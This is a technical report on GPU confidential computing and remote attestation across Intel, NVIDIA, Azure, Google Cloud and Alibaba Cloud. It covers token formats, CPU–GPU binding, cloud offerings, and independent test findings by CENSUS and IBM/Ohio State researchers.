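1. Client software in the confidential VM collects a TDX quote from the CPU. Through the NVIDIA driver, it also collects an attestation report and certificate chain from each GPU, using the verifier's nonce.
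2. The client sends all the evidence to Trust Authority in one request, which can include up to eight GPUs.
3. Trust Authority verifies the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
4. NRAS checks the GPU evidence against NVIDIA's manifests and returns its own signed token.
5. Trust Authority verifies the certificate behind that token and puts the GPU results into a token of its own, next to the results for the CPU.
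6. The relying party applies its policy to the combined token.

Eight GPUs are enough for the standard servers that NVIDIA's multi-GPU modes support. A training cluster with thousands of GPUs would produce a separate token for each server, and the attestation flow has no step that combines the tokens.

If NVIDIA's NRAS is unavailable when a customer requests a combined token, Intel returns no token at all, not even for the CPU. A long delay can also cause the nonce to expire before the check finishes, so Intel advises customers to build in retries. It also recommends supplying an NVIDIA API key, because NRAS is not guaranteed to be available for requests without one.

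Trust Authority can use a local NVIDIA verifier instead of making a live call to NRAS, but in June 2026 Intel was still working to make the local option handle errors in the same way as the NRAS one.

In Intel's sample token, which Intel signs, the GPU's results appear as ordinary fields. A relying party that receives only those fields has to trust Intel to have checked NVIDIA's signature and copied the results correctly. This makes little difference to a customer who already trusts Intel's CPU. An inspector trying to depend on fewer companies would also want the original evidence, to repeat the checks.

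Intel also offers attestation of the GPU alone, but warns that this is not a complete confidential computing solution. A GPU-only token might still help someone who wanted to identify a chip and did not care about the VM using it.

### How Azure and Google connect the two

*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) describes a design for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that uses a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM stores measurements in extend-only registers, like those of TDX, and signs them on request. A virtual TPM does this in software. Azure runs it in a small privileged layer inside the confidential VM, separate from the customer's operating system. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) shows the same division, in which AMD's processor measures the lower layers and the virtual TPM measures what starts above them.

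The design creates a chain from AMD's hardware to the GPU. AMD's processor measures the layer that contains the virtual TPM and attests to the TPM's root key. The virtual TPM records the operating system's start-up. The driver then obtains the GPU's attestation report, and an agent, a small program in the VM, can add the GPU's measurements to the virtual TPM's registers. A remote party receives the register values, the TPM's certificates and AMD's report, and can follow the whole chain.

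However, the agent is ordinary software in the customer's VM, so the chain reaches the GPU only if the VM includes an agent and the remote party has reason to trust it. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the step as something an agent can do. When Azure previewed its H100 machines in November 2023, customers initiated the attestation requests, according to Microsoft's *Preview* (2023).

The customer must also trust the layer that contains the virtual TPM. AMD's processor can prove which version of the layer is running, but somebody still has to decide whether that version is safe. ANSSI warns that cloud providers often supply part of the software inside a confidential VM, and this layer is an example.

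Google Cloud instead tells customers to turn on Secure Boot, which allows the VM to load only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. Google considers this check essential because the driver opens the SPDM session and acts as the root of trust for attesting the GPU. A separate tool, nvattest, then collects and verifies the GPU's evidence, in either one step or two.

Customers request the TDX or SEV-SNP report with different tools. Google's hosted verifier, Google Cloud Attestation, works only with AMD SEV machines and checks evidence from a virtual TPM that Google manages. A customer who combines TDX with an NVIDIA GPU must therefore write the CPU check or use another company's service, then connect the result to the output of nvattest.

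### A proposed common format

Each verifier has its own token format, so a relying party that accepts results from several verifiers has to interpret each format separately. Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and which the IETF says to cite only as work in progress. The version of 21 May 2026 was an individual submission, with no formal standing in the IETF's standards process.

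A newer version, dated 19 July 2026, keeps the same trust rules and expires on 20 January 2027. Kostal and colleagues mainly revised the claims about the VM's operating system, replacing Azure-specific names with general TPM ones and adding a claim for whether the TPM is physical, virtual or firmware-based. The proposal also goes beyond the product Microsoft documents, since Azure's list of confidential GPU machines contains only the combination of AMD SEV-SNP and the H100.

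The proposed token has separate sections for the CPU, the VM's operating system and each GPU. It also contains an overall result and a temporary public key that the relying party can use to encrypt secrets for the VM.

#### All or nothing

Under the draft's base scenario, a relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component in the token is trusted and bound to the others. The draft does not allow for partial trust, such as sending work to seven trusted GPUs and excluding an untrusted eighth.

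The all-or-nothing rule is simple to apply and makes customers less likely to misjudge a partial failure, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. Google Cloud warns of a known fault in which GPU attestation fails because the measurement record at index 9 does not match. Until Google and NVIDIA fix it, customers have to stop the VM completely and start it again. Under the all-or-nothing rule, this fault in one GPU would block the release of keys to the whole machine.

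#### The claim that everything is bound

An optional claim, which can be true, false or unknown, indicates whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". To apply the all-or-nothing rule strictly, a relying party would have to require that the claim be present and true.

The draft does not specify how to prove binding or what evidence would justify a value of true, so two verifiers could both report true after making different checks. The claim gives a relying party a standard place to find the answer, but the relying party still needs to know how the verifier reached that answer.

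#### A fixed set of GPUs that do not share data

Kostal and colleagues assume that the VM keeps the same GPUs from deployment onwards. The token describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected, so adding a GPU to a running VM would break the trust model. The software inside the VM would have to refuse the new GPU, because the host controls which devices it attaches and the tenant does not trust the host. The token in the draft's example is valid for eight hours, which leaves plenty of time for such a change.

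The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share the customer's confidential data with each other over connections such as NVLink. This excludes an important use of the hardware, because a model too large for one GPU usually runs across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA supports this on its Blackwell servers with encrypted NVLink. To cover those servers, the draft would need a wider trust model, including some way to show that each GPU shares data only with the right GPUs.

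#### What the token reports about each GPU

Most of the GPU claims repeat checks that NRAS already makes, such as those on the signature, nonce, certificates and manifests. One new claim records the purpose of the check. An operator inspecting the infrastructure and a tenant about to send data can both check the same GPU, and the claim prevents a relying party from accepting a result issued for the other purpose. Another optional claim contains the GPU's public attestation key, which a verifier could compare with the key the driver sees.

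The draft also sorts the GPU's measurements into those that match a reference value, those that have no reference value in the manifests, and those that contradict one. In the example token, the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware have no reference value, yet the GPU's overall status is "affirming", the positive result. The CPU's status is also affirming, even though its platform is out of date and has two Intel security advisories against it.

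The example does not describe a real machine, and it identifies the GPU as a Hopper model in one field and as Blackwell in others. It still shows that the format permits a positive result alongside unresolved details. A relying party with strict requirements would have to read the separate claims or know the verifier's policy. The optional field for the original evidence would help an inspector check both the claims and the policy.

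### What binding would require

A dishonest host could try to defeat a combined check by substitution. It could attach a tampered device to the VM, forward the customer's nonce to a genuine GPU in another server, and return that GPU's report. Both the CPU's and the GPU's reports would then have valid signatures and the right nonce. To rule this out, a verifier needs to establish that:

- the VM is running an approved driver and approved software for collecting evidence;
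- the driver's encrypted session ends at the GPU that signed the report;
- the CPU's signed evidence includes the GPU's report or a hash of it, so that nobody can exchange it for another;
- the evidence covers every GPU that the VM uses.

Only the driver can check which device is at the other end of its session. In NVIDIA's design, the VM fetches the GPU's report over that session, which should expose a substitute device if the driver is trustworthy. A remote party relies on the CPU's report to learn whether the driver is trustworthy, so a weak measurement of the VM undermines the binding even if the GPU's own report is sound.

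The existing and proposed arrangements differ in how much of this they provide.

| Arrangement | What connects the CPU's evidence to the GPU's |
|---|---|
| Separate checks, as on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud | Nothing by default; the customer can add a hash of the GPU's report to the CPU's custom data |
| Policy inside the VM | Measured software checks the GPU before the workload uses it |
| Azure's 2023 design | An agent adds the GPU's measurements to a virtual TPM whose root key AMD's processor vouches for |
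| Intel Trust Authority | One request and one token, containing evidence that Intel describes as independent |
| Draft by Kostal and colleagues | A claim that the components are bound, with no method for proving it |

For a tenant, the policy inside the VM comes closest to full binding, because the verifier that checks the GPU runs in the same VM as the driver that will send data to the GPU. This works only if the CPU's measurement covers the driver, the verifier and everything that could interfere with them. Azure's design has a similar strength and also gives the remote party the GPU's measurements.

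Intel's combined token is convenient, but it does not bind the two results it contains, even if both reports contain the same nonce. A customer could strengthen the flow by placing a hash of the GPU's report in the TDX quote, if the relying party also checked the hash. Intel's description of the composite flow does not include this step.

Newer hardware may reduce the dependence on the driver. TDISP gives the CPU and GPU a common procedure for admitting the GPU to the VM's trusted environment. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a format for the evidence that a device assigned to a confidential VM must provide. The IETF's working group on remote attestation had adopted this draft by September 2026, so it has progressed further than the one by Kostal and colleagues.

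### Binding the parts of a whole server

A tenant's token covers the GPUs attached to one VM, but an inspector may want to check a whole server. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, a separate Internet-Draft by Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (September 2026), proposes a format for whole-server checks. It is meant for the server's operator and does not cover tenants' checks.

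In one design, a lead attester, such as a security chip on the server, signs a single token containing its own measurements, the verifier's nonce and a hash of each device's evidence. The devices' original signed reports travel with the token. The verifier checks the lead attester's signature, recomputes each hash, and then checks every device's own signature and nonce. A GPU report altered after the lead attester signs will no longer match its hash, and one invented beforehand will fail the check of the GPU's signature.

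This approach suits an inspection better than a tenant's token does, because Sun and colleagues do not trust the software that collects the evidence. That software could drop or mislabel a device's report but should not be able to forge one. An owner under inspection would be similarly limited, as long as they could not obtain the signing keys. If the owner stole the lead attester's key, its signature would no longer be reliable evidence of which devices belonged together, but the GPUs' own signatures would still be reliable.

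The signed token does not prove that evidence was collected from every device. To check this, the verifier must compare the devices' proven identities with a trusted list of what each server should contain. An inspector could compile this list when the servers were installed. TDX evidence can help on the CPU side, since one of the fields that Kostal and colleagues include identifies the individual physical platform. With the list, the inspector could detect a GPU that was missing from the token or replaced by a different one. A match would still not prove that the GPU was physically in the server, because the design does not rule out an owner relaying messages to a GPU located elsewhere.

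## Which clouds have offered confidential GPUs since 2023

Microsoft's Azure began offering GPUs in confidential mode in November 2023, and Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud have since done the same. Most of their machines give each confidential VM a single GPU, which is enough to run or adapt small and medium-sized models. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and confidential computing has been slower to reach the systems that run them.

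### The Ampere preview

Azure first tried GPU attestation on an older NVIDIA chip, the Ampere-generation A100. Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* (2022) invited customers to sign up for a private preview, a trial open only to customers the provider admits, with up to four A100s per VM.

The A100 had a feature called Ampere Protected Memory, in which NVIDIA's driver and the GPU exchanged keys and encrypted the data they sent each other over PCIe. The GPU decrypted the data only inside an isolated area. NVIDIA gave each A100 a unique identity during manufacture, so a customer could attest the GPU remotely.

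The preview VMs were only partly protected on the CPU side. They had secure boot and a virtual TPM, which help establish what software a VM started with but do not encrypt its memory. Microsoft did not name a CPU technology, such as SEV-SNP, that would have hidden the memory from the host. Without one, a malicious host could have copied the data before the driver encrypted it.

For the H100, which gained its confidential mode in 2023, Azure added SEV-SNP, so that both the CPU and the GPU had a TEE.

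### Azure

Microsoft announced the preview of its H100 machines on 15 November 2023 and asked customers to sign up. The machines became generally available, meaning Microsoft considered them ready for production use, on 24 September 2024. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) lists two regions at launch, East US 2 and West Europe. NVIDIA's announcement for the same day, *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines* (Su, 2024), calls Azure the first cloud provider to offer confidential computing with H100s.

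Azure sells the machine in one size, which Microsoft says has one H100 NVL GPU with 94 GB of memory, 40 cores of a fourth-generation AMD EPYC processor and 320 GiB of system memory. Hande recommends it for small and medium-sized models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Llama 2.

That recommendation follows from the GPU's 94 GB of memory. Model weights stored at 16-bit precision take two bytes per parameter, so the GPU could hold at most 47 billion parameters, with no space left for the data the model is working on. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and would fit only in compressed form.

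The service is also less flexible than an ordinary VM. Customers cannot resize a confidential GPU VM, because it runs on specialised hardware, and Microsoft lists Ubuntu 22.04 as the only qualified operating system. Azure also cannot use live migration, which providers use during maintenance to move a running VM to another server. This helps attestation, because a running VM should stay on the hardware that the customer checked.

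In March 2026, the H100 machine was still the only entry on Azure's list of confidential GPUs. By February 2026, Microsoft had made VMs with Intel TDX generally available in two western US regions, but these are general-purpose and high-memory machines without GPUs. Azure has also introduced machines that pair Intel processors with the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for graphics and AI. Microsoft's announcement of new sizes for these machines does not mention confidential mode, although NVIDIA has supported that mode on the RTX PRO 6000 since August 2025.

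### Google Cloud

Google announced its first confidential GPU machines in April 2024 but took more than a year to make them generally available. Two Google publications give different dates for the preview.

In *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*, Lugani and Porter (2024) promised a private preview of H100 machines "later this year". According to an editor's note added to the post, the machines were in preview as of October 2024, but Google Cloud dates the start of the preview to 25 April 2025 in its release notes.

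Most likely, the private preview began in October 2024 and the public preview in April 2025. A mistake in the editor's note is less likely, because its dates for two other products, in June and September 2024, match the release notes. Customers without an invitation could join from 25 April 2025. General availability followed on 31 July 2025, ten months after Azure's.

The product was also smaller than the announcement suggested. Lugani and Porter described machines that would use Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's mode for eight-GPU servers, but the machine Google released has one H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. In *From clicks to clusters*, Young and Lugani list one zone in Europe and two in the United States (a zone is a separate group of facilities within a region).

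Customers can use the machine as an ordinary confidential VM or as part of a cluster run by Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Google also released a preview of an H100 version of Confidential Space, its product for organisations that want to combine sensitive data without showing it to each other.

Google's own verifier checks the TDX measurements in Confidential Space, but not for an ordinary confidential VM. Young and Lugani say that using Intel's service, which has a free tier, gives a stronger separation of duties, because the company checking the machine is then not the one renting it out.

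Google added a machine with one Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, and a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. It entered preview on 16 June 2026 and became generally available on 7 August. According to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its confidential computing software, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the data it exchanges with its external memory chips. The H100 does not have this protection.

However, the CPU uses AMD's older SEV, not SEV-SNP. Lugani and Porter explain that SEV-SNP adds memory integrity protection, which helps stop a malicious hypervisor from replaying old data or rearranging the VM's memory. The CPU evidence also comes from Google's virtual TPM. The older H100 machine, where Intel's hardware signs the report, is therefore better for a customer who wants to trust Google as little as possible.

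Google has also begun to apply confidential computing to its TPUs, the AI chips it designs as an alternative to GPUs. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described the first confidential TPU, the TPU 8tx, which Google pairs with AMD processors. Because Google both designs the TPU and runs the cloud, a customer cannot rely on a separate accelerator company to vouch for the chip.

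### Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, last updated in March 2026, documents a family of machines called gn8v-tee. They run in one zone in Beijing and combine Intel TDX with one or eight GPUs. The documentation does not give a launch date.

It does not name the GPU either, but two details point to the Hopper generation. The VBIOS version in the sample output begins with 96.00, as does every Hopper version NVIDIA lists, and the eight-GPU machines use Protected PCIe, which works only on Hopper. NVIDIA's list covers the H100 and H200 as well as the H800 and H20, two models made for the Chinese market under US export controls. The sample does not show which of these Alibaba uses.

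Customers check the GPUs with NVIDIA's local verifier. In the eight-GPU example, the verifier also checks the four NVSwitches, the chips that route traffic between the GPUs. On an eight-GPU machine, one status command normally reports that confidential computing is off, which can be misleading. A second command shows whether Protected PCIe is on.

The "local" checking process still relies on Alibaba. Under Alibaba's instructions, customers download the verifier from an Alibaba storage site in Beijing. The verifier then checks for revoked certificates through an Alibaba service instead of NVIDIA's. When it uses that service, it omits the nonce that would tie each answer to a particular request.

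A tenant who followed these instructions would check Alibaba's machines with software and revocation data from Alibaba. If NVIDIA still signs the revocation responses, Alibaba could not forge one, but without a nonce it could pass on an old response that had not yet expired. A cautious tenant could compare the verifier with NVIDIA's published code and get the revocation data directly from NVIDIA.

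The same arrangement is somewhat relevant to international verification because it shows that a Chinese company can host part of the checking process inside China, although the chip's vendor still supplies the expected measurements.

### From one GPU to eight

Hopper's standard confidential mode gives each VM a single GPU, and NVIDIA didn't add support for running several such VMs on one server until its August 2025 release. Before then, a provider with an eight-GPU server would have struggled to rent out all the GPUs separately in confidential mode.

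Hopper offers only Protected PCIe for models that need more than one GPU. This mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so the tenant must trust that nobody is tapping the links inside the server.

The mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, so a customer who needs two or four GPUs must rent all eight or do without the protection. NVIDIA also lists two limits on encryption:

- The software cannot replace its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could collect a large amount of encrypted data and try to break the key, and the only way to get new keys is to shut down the VM and start another.
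- Each transfer between the CPU and a GPU needs a number that has not been used before with the same key. These numbers are 96 bits long, and if a GPU runs out of them, transfers fail and the application crashes.

More GPUs also need more of the unencrypted memory that serves as a shared buffer between the CPU and the GPUs. Alibaba Cloud warns that an eight-GPU machine may fail to start if the customer attaches extra disks or network interfaces, because these use the same memory. The buffer is limited to 1 GiB by default, and Alibaba tells customers to raise the limit to 8 GB.

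Blackwell was designed to support up to eight GPUs per confidential VM, with encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list support for only one GPU per VM and describe the limit as temporary. Intel's 2026 sample token contains results for two Blackwell GPUs, which suggests that NVIDIA has since lifted the limit.

In August 2025, NVIDIA declared single-GPU confidential mode ready for general use on the B200, its Blackwell chip for large AI systems. Customers may still have trouble finding a machine that offers it. Azure's list from March 2026 does not include a confidential B200, and neither do Google Cloud's release notes up to September 2026.

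Connecting several servers is even harder. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, confidential mode is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly into and out of a GPU's memory. Large training clusters use it to avoid sending every exchange through the CPU. Customers could still connect confidential VMs over an ordinary network, but data would have to take the longer route through CPU memory.

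### Racks, switches and network cards

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA designs both the 72 Rubin GPUs and the 36 Vera CPUs in each Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. VentureBeat describes the NVL72 as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them.

Azure announced a technology preview on 17 November 2026, which Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* presents as a first step towards future products. The demonstration used only one node with four GPUs, an eighteenth of the rack's total.

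The preview uses what Microsoft calls Confidential Bare Metal Instances. Bare metal means the customer rents the physical machine without a provider's hypervisor. The customer controls the host operating system, so the operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base, while the provider stays outside it.

Microsoft designed the demonstration to run in this order:

1. The node produces two CPU tokens. The platform token contains measurements of the machine's firmware, and the tenant token contains measurements of the customer's host kernel.
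2. Each of the four GPUs supplies measurements of its firmware and configuration.
3. A small local verifier checks the signatures and nonces, and confirms that the two CPU tokens belong together.
4. The verifier compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's expected values and confirms that all four GPUs are in the bare-metal confidential mode.
5. The node loads a language model with 397 billion parameters, split across the four GPUs, and answers a request.

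The customer does not have to trust the UEFI firmware that starts the machine, because the CPU begins a new chain of measurements after that firmware has run. Microsoft calls this a dynamic root of trust for measurement.

The tenant token helps an inspector because it identifies the kernel that controls the whole node, whereas a tenant's report on the H100 machines describes only one VM. However, the inspector has to rely more on NVIDIA. On Azure's H100 machines, AMD signs the CPU's evidence and NVIDIA signs the GPU's, but on Vera Rubin all the evidence traces back to an NVIDIA root certificate.

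The binding between CPU and GPU is also unclear. Microsoft's list of the verifier's checks includes binding the two CPU tokens to each other, but not to the GPUs' reports.

Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, reports that Vera Rubin racks are already running in Azure data centres. He says the two companies are still working to extend confidential computing to whole racks.

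Rack-scale systems depend heavily on switches and network cards, which have their own firmware. NVIDIA now supports attestation for several of these devices. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch, three generations of ConnectX network card and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. These devices produce their attestation reports using SPDM 1.1, the same protocol version the GPUs use.

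NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements for these devices in CoRIM, a standard format for reference values, and says this helps others build their own verifiers. As with the GPUs, those verifiers would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates and expected values.

These reports could be part of a whole-server check like the one Sun and colleagues propose. A valid report from a network card would show that the card is genuine and runs the expected firmware, but not which other machines it connects to. An inspector therefore could not use the report alone to map a cluster or find an undeclared one.

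### What customers can rent, and how widely they use it

The table covers the offerings from Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud.

| Offering | GPU | CPU technology | GPUs per VM | Verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, Ampere preview | A100 | Secure boot and virtual TPM; no memory encryption named | Up to 4 | Not named | Private preview, March 2022 |
| Azure NCC H100 v5 | H100 NVL | AMD SEV-SNP | 1 | Customer starts the check inside the VM | Preview November 2023; generally available September 2024 |
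| Google Cloud A3 | H100 | Intel TDX | 1 | nvattest for the GPU; Intel's service or the customer's own verifier for the CPU | Public preview April 2025; generally available July 2025 |
| Google Cloud G4 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | AMD SEV | 1 | nvattest for the GPU; Google's verifier for the CPU | Preview June 2026; generally available August 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud gn8v-tee | Hopper, model not named | Intel TDX | 1 or 8 | NVIDIA's local verifier, with Alibaba's revocation service; separate TDX check | Documented in March 2026; launch date not given |
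| Azure Vera Rubin | Rubin | NVIDIA Vera CPU, bare metal | No VM; 4 GPUs in the demonstration | Local verifier | Technology preview, November 2026 |

This survey of the market is incomplete. It leaves out Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the specialised GPU clouds often called neoclouds, but their omission does not mean they have no such service. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promotes confidential bare metal for clouds, neoclouds and companies' own data centres, but it describes where the technology can run, not which providers rent it out.

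Some customers use these machines through another company. Super Protocol, which runs a marketplace for AI models and data, told Google that it had added the H100 machines to its own infrastructure. Counting only cloud providers therefore misses some companies that sell access to confidential GPUs, but adding those companies' machines to the total would count some hardware twice.

Microsoft, Google and Alibaba Cloud do not disclose in their announcements or documentation how many confidential GPUs they operate, how many customers rent them or how often those customers check an attestation report. The last figure would be especially useful because a customer can turn on confidential mode without ever checking a report.

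The providers instead name customers and describe trials. In Hande's announcement, OpenAI's head of security says the company worked with Azure to test confidential processing of audio with Whisper. Other customers had experimented with detecting unusual behaviour in video, working on private car designs and analysing financial data from several subsidiaries. These examples show that large companies were interested, but most are tests or plans, and all come from a page promoting the product.

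At launch, Google's confidential GPUs were available in far fewer places than its confidential CPUs. When Google made its confidential H100 machines generally available in three zones, it offered TDX on one family of ordinary CPU machines in 21 zones, according to Young and Lugani. Zones vary in size, so these counts give only a rough indication of scale, not the number of GPUs.

The largest confidential VM in the table has eight GPUs, far fewer than large-scale training uses. Salvator reports that Azure used 10,240 NVIDIA GPUs in a 2026 training benchmark, but does not say whether the run used confidential mode. Matching that number would take 1,280 of these VMs, each with its own set of attestation reports, and an inspector would still need evidence that all of them had worked on the same training run.

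## What independent testers and users found

Most public information about GPU attestation comes from NVIDIA and the cloud providers that rent out its chips. Two outside teams have examined the H100's confidential mode in detail. The security company CENSUS, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), tested Google's machines with a customer's access. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University also controlled the host, so they could see what a hostile provider would see. The rest of the evidence is customers' forum posts, faults that vendors list in their documentation, and one hosting company's account of an outage.

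### CENSUS's tests on Google Cloud

CENSUS took part in Google's private preview of its H100 machines to find out whether a customer could extend a chain of trust from the CPU to the GPU. CENSUS shared its findings with Google and Intel for comment and issued a revised version on 25 April 2025.

The machines combined H100 GPUs with Intel processors that support TDX. Customers could not yet start them from Google's website or command-line tool, so CENSUS requested them through instance groups, a Google feature for managing several VMs together. Setting up a machine took about 20 minutes, whereas ordinary H100 requests could wait up to two weeks.

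CENSUS considered it a practical safeguard that the GPU must be put in its ready state after every reboot, but observed that the state has no technical definition and does not appear in the attestation report. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list a known issue in which a GPU in developer mode starts with the ready setting already on, so it accepts work before anyone has checked it. Attestation fails in that mode, so a tenant will notice the problem only if they run the check. NVIDIA advises attesting the GPU before using it.

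### Joining the two checks by hand

Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems. CENSUS therefore wrote its own procedure, with a server program inside the confidential VM and a client program on the customer's side. The server used an unencrypted connection for the CPU check and an encrypted one (HTTPS) for the GPU check.

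1. The client sends a nonce. The server generates a key pair and a certificate, then obtains a TDX quote whose custom data field contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate. It returns the quote and the certificate.
2. The client checks the quote's signature against Intel's root certificate and compares the measurements with known good values.
3. The client confirms that the quote contains its nonce.
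4. The client hashes the certificate and confirms that the quote contains the same hash.
5. The client connects to the encrypted address and confirms that the server there uses the same certificate. The server generates a second nonce and checks that the GPU is ready, in confidential mode and not in developer mode. It then runs the GPU attestation and returns a token.
6. The client validates the token with NRAS and applies its own policy to the claims.
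7. The client uploads its work through the same server.

The certificate binds the network connection to the VM. Its private key exists only inside the VM, and the quote signed by Intel's technology contains the certificate's hash. A host that redirected the client to another machine could not complete the encrypted connection without the key.

The link to the GPU depends more on software. The server picks the GPU's nonce, so the client has to rely on the server program to request a new report from the GPU attached to this VM. That reliance is justified only if the CPU's measurements cover the server program. The procedure also does not put the GPU's report, or a hash of it, into the TDX quote.

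CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally work as intended, and its tests support this for a properly configured machine. The company does not describe trying to get a tampered GPU or a forged report past the checks, so its results do not show how well the checks detect cheating.

The procedure required custom programming that few customers would want to do. It is unclear whether customers still need to do it on Google Cloud. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, its service supports GPUs at certain unnamed cloud providers.

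### Which measurements CENSUS could reproduce

A customer can compare a measurement with a value that the vendor publishes, but a match shows only that the machine runs what the vendor says it should. Building the software from source code and getting the same hash is stronger evidence. CENSUS tried to reproduce several of the values behind a TDX quote, with mixed results.

| Component | Result |
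|---|---|
| Quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs TDX quotes | Rebuilt from source; the hash matched Intel's version |
| VM firmware | Hash reproducible with Google's tool, but Google did not provide the source code |
| Boot chain, runtime register 1 | Matched exactly |
| Boot chain, runtime register 0 | Not calculated in advance, because events during start-up make it vary |
| Boot chain, later registers | Stayed at zero, as expected for a VM that starts its kernel directly |
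| TDX module | No official method for rebuilding it |

A TDX virtual machine (VM) needs the quoting enclave because it cannot sign its own quote. The VM obtains a local report that is valid only on the same server. The enclave, which runs outside the VM on the provider's side, turns this report into a signed quote that a remote party can check. CENSUS rebuilt one release of the enclave using Intel's instructions and warned that Intel's build script reuses an old build environment if it finds one, which can change the result.

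To test the boot chain, CENSUS took a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image and packed the kernel, initial file system and start-up options into a single file. It started the VM on Google Cloud and calculated what the registers should contain from the event log, a record of what the VM measured as it booted. The result for register 1 matched exactly, which shows that a customer can account for that value. But the log comes from the machine under test, so a cautious customer would also compare its entries with hashes of the original files.

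Nobody outside NVIDIA could run the equivalent test on the GPU's firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the IBM and Ohio State study, reports that NVIDIA's kernel module is the only open-source component of the GPU's confidential computing system. A customer can confirm that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but cannot inspect the source code to see what it does.

### What CENSUS had to take on trust

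Google's firmware starts the VM, so a flaw or back door in it could undermine everything that loads afterwards. Google signs the firmware file and provides a tool for checking its measurement. But CENSUS found that, without the source code, a customer must either accept the firmware blindly or put considerable effort into reverse engineering it.

The TDX module poses a similar problem. The quote contains the module's hash, but CENSUS had to treat it as a black-box value. A field that should identify the module's signer was empty. Intel told CENSUS that this is expected when Intel itself is the signer, but customers still cannot confirm the signer from the quote.

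Intel's control over signing keys would matter most to an inspector. Intel fuses two secret keys into each processor and keeps a copy of one, from which it can derive the private key that certifies the processor's attestation key. According to CENSUS, Intel could alter a quote, sign it again and still present a valid certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and a tenant who uses an Intel CPU already trusts Intel to act in good faith. But an inspector from a rival state would have to consider whether Intel, or a government able to pressure it, might fabricate evidence.

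NVIDIA runs the certificate authority for its GPUs, so it could generate a new key and certify it as belonging to a genuine GPU. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of each GPU's identity key, which would prevent it from signing with that key later but not from certifying a new one. An inspector could detect such a key only by comparing it with a list of keys recorded before the dispute arose.

CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's verification service and reported it. CENSUS called the bug non-malicious but did not describe it or say whether Intel had fixed it. It concluded that customers should compare each token with the original quote, because a customer who reads only the token is trusting the service instead of the hardware.

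Customers who store encrypted data between sessions face the same choice between outside control and self-reliance. An external key broker can withhold the disk's key if something goes wrong, but the VM cannot open its disk when the broker is unreachable. A virtual TPM can instead seal the key so that only the same VM in the same state can recover it. The VM then needs no connection, but CENSUS points out that nobody outside can revoke the key, even after an intruder has taken over the VM.

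### The view from the host

The IBM and Ohio State team published its study in 2025 and presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems. The team wanted to work out how an H100 protects data in confidential mode, since NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications.

Gu and colleagues added code to NVIDIA's open kernel module to record what it exchanged with the GPU. They compared these records with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum replies. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what a malicious provider could learn. They labelled their explanations of components they could not observe as speculation.

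The team captured the commands that the driver sent to the GSP and interpreted them using codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. It recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP over the life of one VM. It also wrote a program to cause memory errors so it could trace the resulting error messages back to the CPU.

CENSUS had also examined the driver's encryption keys. Both teams counted 44 in active use, divided among the GPU's components in the same way, which makes a misreading less likely. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the GPU's closed firmware, because both counts describe how the driver organises its keys.

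### The register scan

In confidential mode, a firewall should hide most of the GPU's registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| What the GPU returned | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
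| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With confidential mode off, 7.94% of fields, or about 333,000, had visible values. Turning the mode on cut that number by more than 99%, which is good independent evidence that the firewall works as NVIDIA describes.

The remaining 1,042 fields in the scan are unexplained. NVIDIA keeps some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain which ones remain visible and why. Some may contain only harmless status information.

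The true number of readable registers could also be higher, because a readable register containing zero would look the same as a hidden one. The scan tested only whether the host could read registers. A host that could write to an important register might change how the GPU behaves, which would usually be more serious than reading one.

### What the host can still observe

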